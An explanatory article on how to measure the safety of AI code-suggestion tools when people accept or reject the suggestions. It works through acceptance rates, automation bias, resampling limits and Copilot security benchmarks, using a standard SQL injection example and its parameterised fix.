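# Safety evaluation of AI suggestion tools whose outputs a person accepts or rejects

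## How suggestion tools work and what can be counted

AI suggestion tools propose text to a person who is already writing. The most familiar kind completes code. As a programmer types, grey text appears after the cursor, and one key press inserts it into the file. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released a preview of its tool Copilot in June 2021 and helped make the format popular. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) liken the early models to "autocomplete for code" in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*. Related tools finish sentences in an email, draft replies to patients, or propose changes to code that the programmer wrote earlier. A *suggestion* is a single candidate output that a tool offers and that a person may accept, edit or ignore.

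Because a person decides which suggestions to use, the model's error rate differs from the rate at which errors reach the people who depend on the finished work. Programmers may reject most of the insecure code a tool suggests, or they may accept it more readily than secure code if it is shorter and easier to read. Safety evaluators therefore have to choose what to count: the flawed suggestions the model generates, those shown on screen, those users accept, or the flaws that remain in the finished work. The ranking of two tools can change depending on which of these is counted, and a given kind of study can usually observe only one or two of them.

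Programmers also hand whole tasks to agents, programs that edit files without asking for approval of each change. GitHub's usage statistics count agents' edits as lines added to a project but not as lines suggested. Even with agents in use, what to count remains an open question. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a company post from October 2025, called completion the most widely used Copilot feature, and the documentation of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, presents inline suggestions as something to use alongside agents. An agent's work also often ends in a proposed change that a person approves or rejects, so people still select what to accept, but they make fewer decisions and each one covers much more code.

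### From the cursor to the screen

A completion begins with an event in the editor, such as a keystroke or a pause. According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, the tool takes the code around the cursor, adds context such as snippets from other open files, and sends the result to a language model as a prompt. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol), picks one, and repeats this until the completion ends. GitHub trains models for this job because general chat models tend to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it.

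Sampling from the same prompt several times yields several candidates. According to Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the 2021 preview of Copilot scored each candidate by combining the probabilities of its tokens, and made the top-scoring candidate the default. Such a score measures how well the candidate continues the code before it, given the patterns in the training data. If programmers have often written something insecurely, the insecure version can score highest.

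Software then decides whether to interrupt the user. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at JetBrains, another maker of code editors. A small *trigger* model uses signals such as typing speed to decide whether to request a completion. A *filter* model, which also has data about the finished completion, can hide it. Other completions go stale because the programmer has typed something else in the meantime. Only 31% of requests to the language model led to a suggestion on screen.

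JetBrains trained both small models on records of what users had accepted. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a related method at Cursor, a rival editor, where the language model itself learns when to stay silent. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Training then assigns a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

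0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, among other things.

Rules like these favor suggestions that programmers are likely to accept, whether or not the code is sound. An insecure line easily passes if it resembles what the programmer was about to type. Tool makers can add separate checks. JetBrains drops code that will not compile, and GitHub describes a filter that blocks insecure code. With or without such checks, programmers see only a filtered subset of the model's suggestions, and the failure rate in that subset may be higher or lower than the rate for all the suggestions generated.

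The user can press Tab to accept a suggestion, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. JetBrains logs Tab as an acceptance, and Escape, a mouse click or a cursor movement as a cancellation. GitHub's usage statistics define acceptance more broadly, covering chat as well as completion. Pressing the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but copying the same text with Ctrl+C does not. An acceptance in these records is a key press or a click, so it gives little information about whether the user has checked the suggestion. De Moor and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that developers often accept a snippet and put off validating it.

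### One query through six stages

Consider a programmer who is building an online shop in which customers can search their own past orders. The programmer types the first line of a function, `def find_orders(db, customer, product):`, and pauses. One candidate from the model reads:

```python
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
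    return db.execute(query)
```

The code assembles a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, by joining fixed text to whatever the customer typed into the search box. Programmers call this string concatenation. It works for ordinary searches. But a customer named ann can type `x' OR '1'='1` as the product, and the database then receives this command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ann' AND product = 'x' OR '1'='1'
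```

The quotation mark after the x closes the product name early, so the database treats the rest of ann's text as part of the command. Since '1'='1' is true of every row, and the OR makes that enough, ann gets every customer's orders. This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, on which the example is modelled, recommends a mechanism that keeps commands and data apart, such as a parameterised query:

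```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (customer, product))
```

The text of the command is now fixed, with question marks as placeholders, and the values are sent separately. The database searches for a product whose name is the whole odd string, including the quotation marks, and finds none.

The number 89 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software weakness that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 entries, and SQL injection ranks second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. A study that counts CWEs therefore counts potential vulnerabilities, some of which no attacker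 could exploit.

Researchers count weaknesses in bulk with a *static analyser*, a program that checks code for them without running it. Pearce and colleagues used GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, which flagged SQL injection in Copilot's top-ranked completion for a login page. This method misses some weaknesses because they depend on more than the source code in view. Researchers also have to decide how to count unfinished code. Pearce and colleagues counted a completion as not vulnerable if it built a query string unsafely but broke off before sending it to the database, although they thought the continued code would probably be vulnerable.

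The shop's query can pass through six stages, and a flaw can drop out, or enter, at several of them.

1. *Generated.* Suppose the model produces ten candidates, of which six concatenate strings and four use placeholders.
2. *Shown.* A concatenating candidate has the highest score and passes the filter, so it appears in grey after the cursor. The other nine stay out of sight.
3. *Accepted.* The programmer presses Tab. The log gains one acceptance, whatever the programmer made of the quotation marks.
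4. *Edited.* The programmer may switch to placeholders, or may rename a variable and leave the weakness alone. Editing can also add a flaw. Placeholders stand for values and cannot stand for column names, so a programmer who wants customers to choose how to sort their orders may concatenate the column name onto a query that was safe until then.
5. *Kept.* A week later the code is still in the file, or someone has deleted it. GitHub measures the characters that users accept and retain, to set them apart from text that users accept and then delete. A query that stays also becomes context for later suggestions, which, as VS Code's documentation warns, can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code.
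6. *Released.* Tests, a colleague's review or a static analyser may catch the query before the shop goes online. If nothing does, ann can read other people's orders.

### The rates

A *flawed suggestion* is one with the defect under test, here an SQL injection weakness. Counting at different stages gives different rates:

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output failure rate | Flawed suggestions generated | All suggestions generated |
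| Failure rate among shown suggestions | Flawed suggestions shown | All suggestions shown |
| Per-accepted-output failure rate | Flawed suggestions accepted | All suggestions accepted |
| Finished-work failure rate | Flaws in the completed work, whoever introduced them | Tasks completed, or lines of code |
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted | Suggestions shown |
| Acceptance ratio | Acceptance rate of flawed suggestions | Acceptance rate of sound suggestions |

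For the shop's query, the per-output failure rate is six in ten, and the rate among shown suggestions is one in one. Over many queries, the acceptance ratio measures the effect of users' choices. A ratio below 1 means their choices remove flaws.

An acceptance rate can rise even when people accept no more suggestions than before. Jackson and colleagues report that a new Cursor model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The finished-work rate can mislead in a similar way, since a tool that leads people to write longer programs can lower the number of flaws per line without changing the number per task.

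The finished-work rate also means little without a comparison group, because people write insecure queries by hand too. MITRE mentions a 2008 attack in which a single injection string compromised many web servers, years before language models wrote production code. The safety question is whether programmers with the tool leave more flaws than similar programmers without it.

Most of these rates also don't count *exposure harm*, the harm a suggestion does by appearing, whether or not the user accepts it. Exposure harm from insecure code is probably small, since rejected code never runs. But a wrong diagnosis or a slanted sentence may influence a user who rejects it.

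### What the user has to check

A single inline completion is the simplest case. The new text appears at the cursor, in code the programmer is working on, and the programmer has to judge whether it is right in that place. VS Code also lets users accept one word or line at a time, so they can keep the start of a query and write the risky part by hand.

Copilot can also open a panel with several suggestions, each with its own accept button, according to GitHub's instructions for JetBrains editors. The user then has to compare the suggestions as well as judge each one. Comparing can help, because a flaw may be easier to notice next to a sound version. But the user may also pick the best suggestion without checking whether it is safe, even when all of them concatenate strings unsafely.

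*Next edit suggestions* are unrequested proposals to change existing code, possibly elsewhere in the project. In VS Code, the Tab key jumps to the proposed change, and a second press accepts it. The user has to check both what the edit removes and what it adds, in code they may not have been reading. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tab, Tab, Bug* that edits across many lines or several files take more effort to verify, and that developers become less likely to inspect them closely.

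Full drafts, such as a complete function or a reply to a patient, take the most effort to review. A reply can be fluent and accurate but leave out something the patient needed to know, and nothing on the screen marks the omission. Reviewers also have to check facts against something outside the draft. GitHub warns that even the short descriptions of code changes that Copilot helps to write may contain plausible but false statements. People also tend to rework a draft before they use it, so recording only whether they accepted it describes their behaviour poorly.

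### Automation bias

People do not always check a tool's suggestions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Ji and colleagues note that users may regard AI-generated code as more secure or trustworthy than code written by people. Lyu and colleagues note that a run of good suggestions can make users less attentive, so a more accurate tool may get less scrutiny when it is wrong.

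Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the programmer accepts the concatenated query although the company's guidelines forbid it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the programmer accepts the version with placeholders, which is safe from injection, but nothing in the shop's code checks that the person asking for ann's orders is ann. The programmer doesn't notice the missing check because no warning appears.

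The failure rate per accepted output can capture the error of commission but can miss the error of omission, because the accepted query counts as sound and no suggestion included the missing check. Someone would have to inspect the finished work to find it. An accepted flaw is also not always a sign of automation bias. A programmer who reads the query carefully but has never heard of SQL injection has no contrary evidence to ignore, and might have written the same line unaided.

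## How human selection changes a failure rate

Two acceptance rates determine how a user's choices change the failure rate. Let *p* be the share of shown suggestions that are flawed, *f* the share of flawed suggestions the user accepts, and *g* the share of sound suggestions the user accepts. If a tool shows 100 suggestions and *p* = 0.4, 40 are flawed and 60 are sound. With *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.30, the user accepts 4 flawed suggestions and 18 sound ones. The failure rate among the 22 accepted suggestions is 18.2%, less than half the 40% rate among those shown.

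The same steps work for any values. Accepted flawed suggestions make up a share *pf* of everything shown, and accepted sound ones a share (1 − *p*)*g*. The per-accepted-output failure rate, *q*, is therefore

*q* = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

The formula is easier to use with odds, the flawed share divided by the sound share. The denominator then cancels, which leaves

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *f* / *g*.

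So the user's choices multiply the odds of a flaw by the acceptance ratio, *f*/*g*. With *p* = 0.4 the odds on screen are 2 to 3. A ratio of one third turns them into 2 to 9, which is 2 in 11, or 18.2%. Other users of the same tool could get quite different results:

| *f* | *g* | Acceptance ratio | Overall acceptance rate | Flawed share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 25% | 40% |
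| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 22% | 18.2% |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 29% | 48.3% |

In the first row, the user accepts flawed and sound suggestions equally often, and any other shared value of *f* and *g* would also give 40%. In the last row, the user prefers flawed suggestions, so selection raises the failure rate. That row also has the highest overall acceptance rate, so a company that ranked tools by acceptance would pick the one with the highest failure rate.

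A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that anyone is checking the suggestions. Suppose a programmer gets 100 suggestions for routine code, 10 of them flawed, and 100 for difficult code, 70 of them flawed. The programmer can't tell flawed suggestions from sound ones within either group, but accepts half of the routine suggestions and a tenth of the difficult ones. The programmer therefore accepts 12 of the 80 flawed suggestions (15%) and 48 of the 120 sound ones (40%), a ratio of 0.375. Only 20% of the accepted suggestions are flawed, compared with 40% of those shown, because the programmer accepts more suggestions for routine code, where flaws are less common. If the programmer accepted half of the difficult suggestions too, 40% of the accepted suggestions would be flawed, the same as the share shown.

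### More suggestions, more flaws

Both failure rates are percentages, and neither depends on how many suggestions a tool makes. If a tool shows *N* suggestions a day, the user accepts *Npf* flawed ones. Compare two tools whose users have the same acceptance rates, *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.30:

| Shown per day | *p* | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed share of accepted suggestions |
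|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 4 | 18 | 18.2% |
| 300 | 0.2 | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |

The busier tool has half the per-output failure rate and less than half the per-accepted-output rate, but it still adds 50% more flaws to the code each day. At *p* = 0.2, the break-even point is 200 suggestions a day. Whether the busier tool is worse overall depends on what its 72 sound suggestions replace, and finding out requires a comparison with work done without the tool.

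The example holds *f* fixed, which favors the better model. If users check less as suggestions improve, *f* rises while *p* falls. Suppose *p* drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and users start accepting flawed suggestions as often as sound ones, 30% of the time. Out of 100 suggestions shown, they now accept 6 flawed ones instead of 4. The flawed share of accepted suggestions rises from 18.2% to 20%, even though the model produces half as many flawed suggestions.

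### Choosing among several candidates

When a tool offers *k* options at once, the failure rate depends on how the user chooses. Suppose each option is flawed with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the user must take one. A perfect chooser fails only if every option is flawed, which happens with probability *p*^*k*. Someone who picks at random fails with probability *p*. Someone who always takes a flawed option when there is one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.4 and three options, these probabilities are 6.4%, 40% and 78.4%.

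Most users fall in between. With three options, a user who is three times as likely to pick any given sound option as any given flawed one picks a flawed option 24.1% of the time. When a user can accept or reject a single suggestion, and accepts sound ones three times as often as flawed ones, only 18.2% of accepted suggestions are flawed. The rate is higher with three options because a user who has to pick one cannot reject all three when all are flawed.

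Independence is the weak assumption here. The options come from one model and one prompt, and whatever made the first option insecure probably affects the others. Suppose that on half of all tasks each option has a 10% chance of a flaw, and on the other half a 70% chance. The average is still 40%, but both extremes move toward it:

| Flaws among three options | Perfect chooser | Random chooser | Worst chooser |
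|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.4% | 40% | 78.4% |
| Clustered in half of the tasks | 17.2% | 40% | 62.2% |
| All three flawed or none | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the last row choice makes no difference at all, however skilled the user.

Vulnerabilities in Copilot's early suggestions were clustered by scenario. Pearce and colleagues published the number of vulnerable options in each of 54 scenarios, and the average share was 46%. If flaws were independent, three options for the same scenario would all be vulnerable about 10% of the time. Drawing three at random from each scenario's published counts gives 21%, because the vulnerable options are concentrated in certain scenarios, including a few where every option was vulnerable.

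Mathematics problems show the same effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from one test set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The figure calculated from each problem's measured solve rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

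Drawing the options from different models helps less than it would if the models failed independently. On the same problems, Iyengar found that mixing Llama with Google's Gemma-7B would improve results by five percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

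### Code that runs

Programmers often decide which suggestions to accept by running the code. For security, this can be close to choosing at random. In the online shop, both the flawed and the sound versions of the query return the right orders for ordinary searches. If 80% of flawed suggestions and 80% of sound ones run, keeping only those that run leaves the flawed share unchanged at 40%.

Human selection can raise the rate of security flaws when people accept the code that runs. Database libraries expect different placeholder symbols, so a safe query with the wrong symbol fails at once, while an unsafe query that concatenates user input into the SQL works with any of them. If 40% of suggestions are flawed, and 90% of the flawed ones run but only 60% of the sound ones do, half of the running code is flawed. Testing whether code runs lowers the share of flawed code only when insecure code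 breaks more often than secure code.

In one experiment, selecting functions that passed basic tests made almost no difference to security. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked students to write a shopping-list program in C. Among students with a completion tool, functions that compiled averaged 2.21 severe weaknesses each, and those that also passed basic tests averaged 2.24. The comparison is rough because the second group contains a different mix of easy and hard functions, but it gives no sign that passing tests selected for security.

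Newer models also write programs that work but are insecure. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran programs from 32 models against ordinary tests and an attack. For the newest flagship models, between 13% and 28% of programs worked but were insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest figure. If a user kept only its working programs, which were 94% of the total, about 30% of those kept would be insecure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar figure for four open-weight models, with 29.2% of working programs insecure.

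When a user chooses programs only by whether they work, the relevant failure rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, which *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) proposes as a separate measure. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) defines a corresponding measure for a user who can also recognise secure code: the chance that at least one of *k* working programs is secure.

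Santos de Moura and colleagues estimated something close to this with 50 attempts per task. The gap shrank in every model family, but each still had tasks where at least one of the 50 programs worked but none was secure. The middle versions of three families (Qwen, GLM and Kimi) did about as well as their predecessors with one attempt but worse with 50, because their flaws had become more concentrated. Log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by inserting line breaks into the input, stayed near its maximum in every family, so switching models would seldom have given a user a safer option.

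### Trying again until something passes

A user can also keep dismissing suggestions until one looks right. Computer scientists call this resampling and have mostly studied it with a *verifier*, software that accepts or rejects each candidate in the user's place.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first titled *Inference Scaling FLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. They had models solve short Python exercises repeatedly, used each exercise's standard tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the solutions that passed. Solutions that failed the larger set were false positives. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

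Resampling cannot remove such errors. In the terms used here, a verifier accepts each candidate with probability *A* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*, and Iyengar derives the chance of ending with a sound result after at most *N* attempts:

(1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the chance of success can never exceed 1 − *q*. With *p* = 0.4, *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.30, one attempt gives a sound result 18% of the time and a flawed one 4% of the time. Ten attempts give 75% and 17%, and unlimited attempts give 81.8% and 18.2%. More attempts make it more likely that the user accepts something, but they don't change the flawed share of what the user accepts.

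That is the favourable case, in which all tasks are equally hard. When difficulty varies, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the more attempts it took. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that any attempt is correct, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that a solution accepted on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The error rate rises because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and after two rejections this is about 97% likely. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same rise in mathematical reasoning. A programmer who has dismissed several completions in a row should therefore check the next one more carefully, although programmers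 are also less patient by then.

If false positives are harmful enough, it can be better to stop generating attempts early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. This is because accepting a solution is worthwhile only if the benefit times 1 − *q* exceeds the penalty times *q*, where *q* is the probability that an accepted solution is wrong. At a penalty of 4, *q* has to be below 20%.

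The paper also found that passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones, so a weak model may never match a strong one, however many attempts it gets. Iyengar later found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the standard tests, against 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. These results don't conflict, because the first is a share of passing solutions and the second is a share of wrong ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes (a lower *p*), but their mistakes are harder to catch (a higher *f*). An evaluator therefore can't measure *f* with one model and reuse it for the next.

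Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had a model check its own answers and found that its reasoning performance kept improving as they increased both sampling and checking. This is compatible with a ceiling, because better checking raises it by lowering *f*/*g*. The ceiling matters most when the checks stay fixed and only the number of attempts grows.

A second check, such as a colleague's review, also multiplies the odds of a flaw by its own acceptance ratio, measured on the work that passed the first check. If the user and the reviewer each have a ratio of one third, the flawed share falls from 40% to 18.2% and then to 6.9%. If the reviewer knows no more about SQL injection than the programmer did, the second ratio may be close to 1 and the review adds little. Iyengar saw both outcomes when language models acted as judges. On a set of science questions,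 replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because many wrong answers got past most of the judges.

Unlike unit tests, people tire, learn, and edit what they accept, so these results apply to human users only by analogy. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, though, so it applies to anyone with a steady *f* above zero.

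### From accepted flaws to harm

Two things are still missing: harm that doesn't pass through acceptance, and the flaws people would have produced anyway. A simple model of the harm a tool adds over some period is

added harm = *Npfsh* + *Npe* + (*W*₁ − *W*₀).

The first term is the harm from accepted flaws, where *s* is the share that survive editing, tests and review, and *h* is the average harm of one that survives. The second term is exposure harm, which averages *e* per flawed suggestion shown. *W*₁ is the harm from flaws that people write themselves while using the tool, and *W*₀ is the harm from all the flaws they would have left without it.

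Outside code security, even a small value of *e* can matter. With *f* = 0.10, a user sees ten flawed suggestions for every one they accept. If seeing one does a tenth as much harm as an accepted flaw that survives, and every accepted flaw survives, exposure doubles the tool's direct harm. Better selection doesn't reduce the exposure term, since the user has already read the suggestion. If the harm comes from a slant that all the suggestions share, *p* drops out and the term becomes *Ne*.

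Whether the busier tool makes software safer depends on what its users would have written without it. They accept 78 suggestions a day, which contain 6 flaws. Suppose they leave a flaw in 10% of comparable pieces of code that they write by hand. If all 78 suggestions replace handwritten code, the users would have written about 7.8 flaws without the tool, so the software gets safer. If only 22 replace handwritten code and the other 56 are extra, they would have written about 2.2 flaws, so the software gets less safe. The values of *p*, *f* and *g* are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether the tool makes software safer.

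In *Lost at C*, students with and without the tool produced severe weaknesses at similar rates but in different total numbers. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe weaknesses with the tool and 2.09 without it. But the assisted group completed 204 of these functions and the unassisted group, which was about the same size, completed only 139, so the assisted students left 451 severe weaknesses in total and the others 290. Sandoval and colleagues compared rates per function and per line, which is reasonable if someone would later have written the functions that the unassisted group did not complete. If the tool leads people to build software that would otherwise not exist, the totals matter more.

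*W*₁ can rise or fall. People may use the time they save to fix other flaws, or they may make more errors of omission.

### Measuring the two acceptance rates

An ordinary usage log gives the overall acceptance rate, *A* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*. That is one equation with three unknowns. An evaluator who also inspects a random sample of shown suggestions learns *p*, and one who inspects a random sample of accepted suggestions learns *q*. The rest follows:

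*f* = *qA* / *p* and *g* = (1 − *q*)*A* / (1 − *p*).

With *A* = 22%, *p* = 40% and *q* = 18.2%, this gives *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.30. The acceptance ratio *f*/*g* can be calculated from *p* and *q* alone, because it equals the odds of a flaw among accepted suggestions divided by the odds among shown ones. Both samples must come from the same users doing the same work, so *p* should not come from a benchmark full of security traps if *q* comes from everyday programming.

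The log also has to keep the text of rejected suggestions and the code around them, and both accepted and rejected suggestions need labels. Sandoval and colleagues found that students accepted 53 of 230 suggestions containing one memory bug, so *f* is about 23% for that bug. Without a matching count of sound suggestions for the same lines, we can't calculate *g* or tell whether the students were avoiding the bug.

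Labelling is slow. The same researchers judged static analysers too error-prone for their purposes and audited the students' programs by hand, which took three people 22 hours each. Labelling errors also bias the result when flaws are rare. Suppose 1% of suggestions are flawed, and an analyser catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Only 14% of the flagged suggestions are then flawed. If users accept 10% of flawed suggestions (*f* = 0.10) and 30% of sound ones (*g* = 0.30), they will accept about 27% of flagged suggestions and 30% of the others. The measured ratio is about 0.9 instead of 0.33, so users seem much worse at spotting flaws than they are.

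An evaluator can prepare a flawed and a sound suggestion for the same place in the code and show each user one of them at random. Task difficulty then can't explain a difference in acceptance between the two. But planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones, and a session full of them may make users more cautious.

### How many trials a rare flaw needs

If a flaw occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance requires about 3/*p* trials, which is roughly 300 suggestions for a flaw that occurs once in a hundred and 3,000 for one that occurs once in a thousand. A test of 300 suggestions that finds no flaw therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

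If 1% of suggestions are flawed (*p* = 0.01) and users accept 10% of the flawed ones (*f* = 0.10), they accept one flawed suggestion for every 1,000 they see. Estimating *f* to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 140 flawed suggestions. To find that many, an evaluator would have to label about 350 suggestions at *p* = 0.4 and 14,000 at *p* = 0.01.

A comparison with unassisted work also needs many tasks. Suppose 20% of finished tasks contain a flaw in one group and 10% in the other. About 200 tasks per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 2% and 1%, it takes about 2,300 per group. Showing that a tool does *not* add many flaws is even harder. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether assistance raised the rate of weaknesses by more than 10%, a margin they took from medical research because software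 security has no accepted one. For tasks with a 20% flaw rate, ruling out a rise to 22% would take about 4,900 tasks per group, even if the tool made no difference. 58 students were enough for their study because severe weaknesses were common, at about two per function.

All these figures assume independent trials, but suggestions to the same person are not independent. In *Lost at C*, one student received 69 of the 230 suggestions with the memory bug. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of suggestions per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are. The divisor grows with *m*, so adding users improves an estimate more than lengthening sessions does. With 50 suggestions each and *r* = 0.1, 10,000 suggestions from 200 people carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

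Estimating *f*, *g* and *p* separately makes rare flaws practical to study. Evaluators can estimate *f* as precisely from about 140 planted flaws, spread over many users, as from 14,000 natural suggestions, and a similar number of sound suggestions is enough to estimate *g*. They can estimate *p* without users, by generating thousands of suggestions, as long as the prompts resemble the code that people write.

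## Benchmarks that score suggestions without a user

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For tools that suggest code, most of the tasks are unfinished programs. An evaluator has the model complete each one and checks the results for weaknesses. No user accepts or rejects the suggestions, so the score estimates only the per-output failure rate on those tasks, *p* in the formulas above.

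### The 2021 test of Copilot

Pearce and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on the 2021 preview of Copilot. They wrote 89 short incomplete programs, called scenarios, each designed so that a naive but working completion could contain a particular weakness. One scenario calls for C code that lists the files in a directory the user names, and another calls for a web page where people can unsubscribe from a mailing list.

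The researchers requested 25 options for each scenario and dropped duplicates and code that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. CodeQL scored most of them, and the researchers marked the rest by hand. Both methods checked only for the weakness that the scenario targeted.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Share vulnerable | Scenarios with a vulnerable top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
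| 18 weaknesses, in Python and C | 54 | 1,084 | 44% | 24 |
| SQL injection, with small changes to the prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% | 4 |
| Chip designs in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% | 7 |

Overall, 40.73% of the options were vulnerable, as were 39.33% of those Copilot ranked first. A programmer who always took the first option would have accepted vulnerable code about as often as one who picked at random. Copilot gave one of its highest scores in the study, 0.96 out of 1, to C code that used memory without checking that the system had allocated it.

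Results varied widely around the average. In the directory scenario, all 21 options let an attacker run commands on the computer. In a scenario about redirecting web visitors only to an approved domain, none of the 18 options was vulnerable. C programs were vulnerable more often than Python programs (50% versus 38%).

Code already in the file had the largest effect on how often suggestions were vulnerable. The researchers took one SQL scenario, in which 6 of 25 options were vulnerable, and changed one thing at a time. When they added another database function, none of 18 options was vulnerable if that function was safe, and 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe. Changes to the comments had weaker effects, some of them the opposite of what one would expect. A comment asking for code "in a secure manner" produced 10 vulnerable options out of 25, and a comment about a fixed SQL injection flaw produced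 12. With so few options per scenario, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The same tool can therefore behave quite differently in two companies, depending on how safe their existing code is.

### The replication

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios with newer versions of Copilot and CodeQL. In the repeat, 27.25% of suggestions were vulnerable, down from 36.54% in the original study. The number of scenarios with a vulnerable first suggestion fell from 11 to 5.

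The starting figure should be 38.35%, the share of vulnerable options that Pearce and colleagues published for Python. The replication's table lists 1 vulnerable option out of 22 for one database scenario, but the original lists 11 out of 21. Correcting this error makes the improvement look slightly larger.

But nearly all of the improvement comes from two weaknesses: poorly protected passwords, and passwords or keys written directly into the code. Without them, the published counts give 35.1% of suggestions vulnerable in the original study and 34.3% in the replication. The scoring of both weaknesses had changed, as well as the tool. Pearce and colleagues counted outdated methods of scrambling stored passwords as vulnerable, while Majdinasab and colleagues ignored the strength of the method. In one password scenario, most of the new suggestions contained errors, and Majdinasab and colleagues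 marked them as not vulnerable. For passwords in the code, the original study's custom CodeQL query no longer worked, so the replication used a different one.

Some of the gain was probably real. GitHub had by then added a filter aimed at hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and unsafe file paths, and the vulnerable share in the SQL scenarios fell from 58% to 44%. But the share with unsafe loading of outside data, which the filter did not target, rose from 29% to 61%. Benchmarks are good at catching this kind of change between versions if the scoring stays the same.

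### How the choice of scenarios sets the result

Pearce and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each of the 18 weaknesses in the main part of their study. With the same tool and weaknesses, the average vulnerable share would have been 23% if they had kept only the scenario with the lowest share for each weakness, and 65% if they had kept only the one with the highest.

All three figures also come from places where a weakness is possible, and much ordinary code offers no such opening. A function that adds two numbers or formats a date has no query to inject into. Over a whole working day, the per-output failure rate is a weighted average,

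*p* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₁ is the share of flawed suggestions in one type of situation, *w*₁ is the share of all suggestions that the tool makes in that situation, and so on. A benchmark measures the *r*s, and its designers choose the *w*s. Suppose that 5% of a programmer's suggestions fall where a weakness is possible, that 40% of those are flawed, and that the rest are all sound. Then *p* is 2%. Both numbers describe the same model correctly, but only 2% describes what this programmer sees.

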